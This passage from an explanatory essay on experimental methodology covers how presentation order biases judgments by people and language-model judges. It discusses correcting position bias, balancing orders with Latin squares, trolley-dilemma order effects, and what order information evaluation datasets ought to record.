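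This correction made FlanT5-11B 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate at picking the summary that people had rated higher. The model was heavily biased toward the second summary, choosing the first only 13% to 26% of the time. FlanT5-3B, which was much less biased, gained about 1 point or less. Counterbalancing alone had kept position bias from favoring either summary, but it had not recovered the preferences that the bias hid.

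Newer models show a similar pattern on a different task. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models that scored one text at a time by choosing from a list of described scores. Each model judged every text ten times, with the list in balanced orders, random orders or one fixed order. Scores from balanced orders agreed with human ratings significantly better than scores from the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, mainly for strongly biased models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose by about 0.08 on both datasets.

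Random orders did almost as well as balanced ones, and for the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave. But removing bias may not account for all of the improvement. At the default temperature of zero, repeating one prompt ten times gives nearly the same answer each time, while changing the order gives varied answers whose errors can partly cancel.

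Liu and colleagues found that accounting for position reduced the error in predicting model judges' choices by 14% to 23%, while the error in predicting human votes fell by only about 1.5%. The larger reduction is unsurprising when the judges' choices depend on position. The adjustment also corrected a mistake in a ranking of six chatbots by moving GPT-4 above Claude v1, matching the order from human votes.

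Consistency can also improve without a gain in accuracy. Zarei and colleagues let judges call two summaries equal and asked them to reflect before deciding, which cut order disagreement by 44% to 65%. They present this only as a test of consistency. A judge that called every pair equal would have no order disagreement, so the share of pairs with a consistent winner matters too.

Cai and colleagues note that a model's preferences can differ systematically from people's even after correction for position. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, because order may have influenced them.

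### Items in a sequence

Swapping the order of two responses does not reduce the influence of the previous item. Mathur and colleagues recommend separate random orders, which turn most of that influence into noise and make scores harder to manipulate. They warn that with a shared order, someone could lower a translation system's score by always placing its output straight after a bad translation.

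Giving each annotator a separate order makes it harder to study differences between annotators. If one annotator is harsher than another, the reason may be her standards or the items she saw first.

Spacing related judgments apart might reduce sequence effects. Mathur and colleagues found no significant sequence effect among good workers who rated headlines for several emotions. They suggest this may be because six other ratings separated one rating of an emotion from the next, but the dataset was small, so this explanation is a guess.

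A language model allows a more complete remedy, because each query can start a new conversation in which no earlier item can influence the answer. Asking for many judgments in one prompt removes this protection. Xu and colleagues found that when a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria changed the scores.

### Orders for several cases

Two cases have only two possible orders, but four have 24 and five have 120, so researchers often use only a few. The Göttingen experiment with five trolley cases used one order and its reverse, so Redirect always came third. Redirect's average rating still differed by 1.32 points between the two orders, which its position cannot explain. But each case was next to the same cases in both orders, so we cannot tell from the ratings which earlier case mattered most.

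A Latin square gives more balance. It is a set of orders in which each case appears exactly once in each position. The following one also makes each case come straight after every other case exactly once:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Group 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Group 4 | D | A | C | B |

For instance, B comes straight after A in group 1, after D in group 3 and after C in group 4. Groups 3 and 4 see the orders of groups 1 and 2 in reverse, so every case comes before every other case in half the orders.

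Rotating the cases would not achieve this. The orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC also put each case in each position once, but B follows A in three of the four. If A were Push and B were Switch, most participants would judge Switch right after the case known to lower its rating.

Even in the balanced square, each pair of neighbouring cases occurs in only one group and at one point in the sequence, so an unusual result could come from that pair, from its position or from the earlier cases. The standard analysis of such designs assumes that a case has the same effect on whatever follows it. The trolley results contradict that assumption, because Push lowered ratings of Switch but not of PosPush.

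If each participant's order is drawn at random from all 24 possible orders of four cases, each pair of neighbouring cases appears equally often on average, and at different points in the sequence. With few participants, chance may leave the orders uneven, so the balanced Latin square is better for small studies and random orders for large ones. With five cases, no set of five orders can balance both positions and neighbours, but a set of ten can.

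### When the average is the wrong target

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are worse. Weighting the two orders equally gives 3.7, but half of the people in that average had just judged Push or Drop, so it doesn't measure how people judge Switch on its own.

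The figure also depends on the design. In a balanced experiment with four cases, Switch would come first for only a quarter of participants. If its average were 4.2 in every later position, the overall average would be 3.95, even though nobody's view of the case had changed.

Averaging across orders makes more sense for two responses on a screen than for a sequence of cases. One response has to come first, and neither arrangement is the natural one. In a sequence, people judge the first case before they have seen any other, so the first-position rating of 3.2 is the right one for measuring how people judge a single case. It suits training data for a system whose users will usually describe one dilemma, and theories about what people think of Switch before they consider a case involving a bridge.

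With four cases in balanced order, a researcher who uses only first answers keeps a quarter of the ratings and, other things being equal, doubles the standard error of each average. With language models, the researcher can avoid this loss by presenting each case in a fresh context, so that every case comes first.

First answers have another weakness when people are still learning to use a scale, as the translation workers may have been. A few practice items could help, but they can also influence the answers that follow, so they should not resemble the cases under study.

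Judging cases together may be better when the verdicts will support a common rule. A hospital deciding whether patients may end their lives there to donate organs should probably consider a patient with multiple sclerosis and one with depression side by side. Each case can raise a consideration that the other doesn't, and patients could fairly complain if the hospital treated them differently without a reason.

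For that purpose, people should read all the cases, in varied orders, before rating any, and should be able to revise their answers. Joint judgment may lead some people to give matching answers only to look consistent.

Balancing the printed order also does not correct for a preference that appears in every version of a question, such as the tendency to affirm in Huang's experiments.

### What to record

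Most of these corrections are impossible if the data contain only the winners. A dataset or evaluation should keep:

- **Positions.** The slot and label of each option in every judgment. Liu and colleagues warn that relabelling the preferred response as "A" erases the information an order term needs.
- **Item order.** The place of each item in the session, what came just before it, and any breaks. For a model, this includes any earlier questions and answers in the conversation.
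- **The original answer.** Ties, refusals and, where available, probabilities, before anyone combines the orders.
- **The judge and the prompt.** An identifier for each annotator, or the model's version, settings and date, and an identifier for each prompt. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, treating judgments of the same prompt as independent produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value only about 83% of the time.
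- **Both-order results.** Using the categories of Zarei and colleagues, the shares of pairs with the same winner in both orders, opposite winners, a tie in one order only, and a tie in both. Opposite winners should be split by slot, so that readers can see the direction of the bias.
- **The flip rate and a baseline.** How often verdicts reverse when the order changes, and how often they reverse when the same order is repeated.

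Published code can handle presentation order sensibly and still not record it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes a sample function that puts two responses in random order, asks a model which is better, and translates the answer back to the original labels. The function then returns the verdict without the order it used, though including it would take one more line of code.
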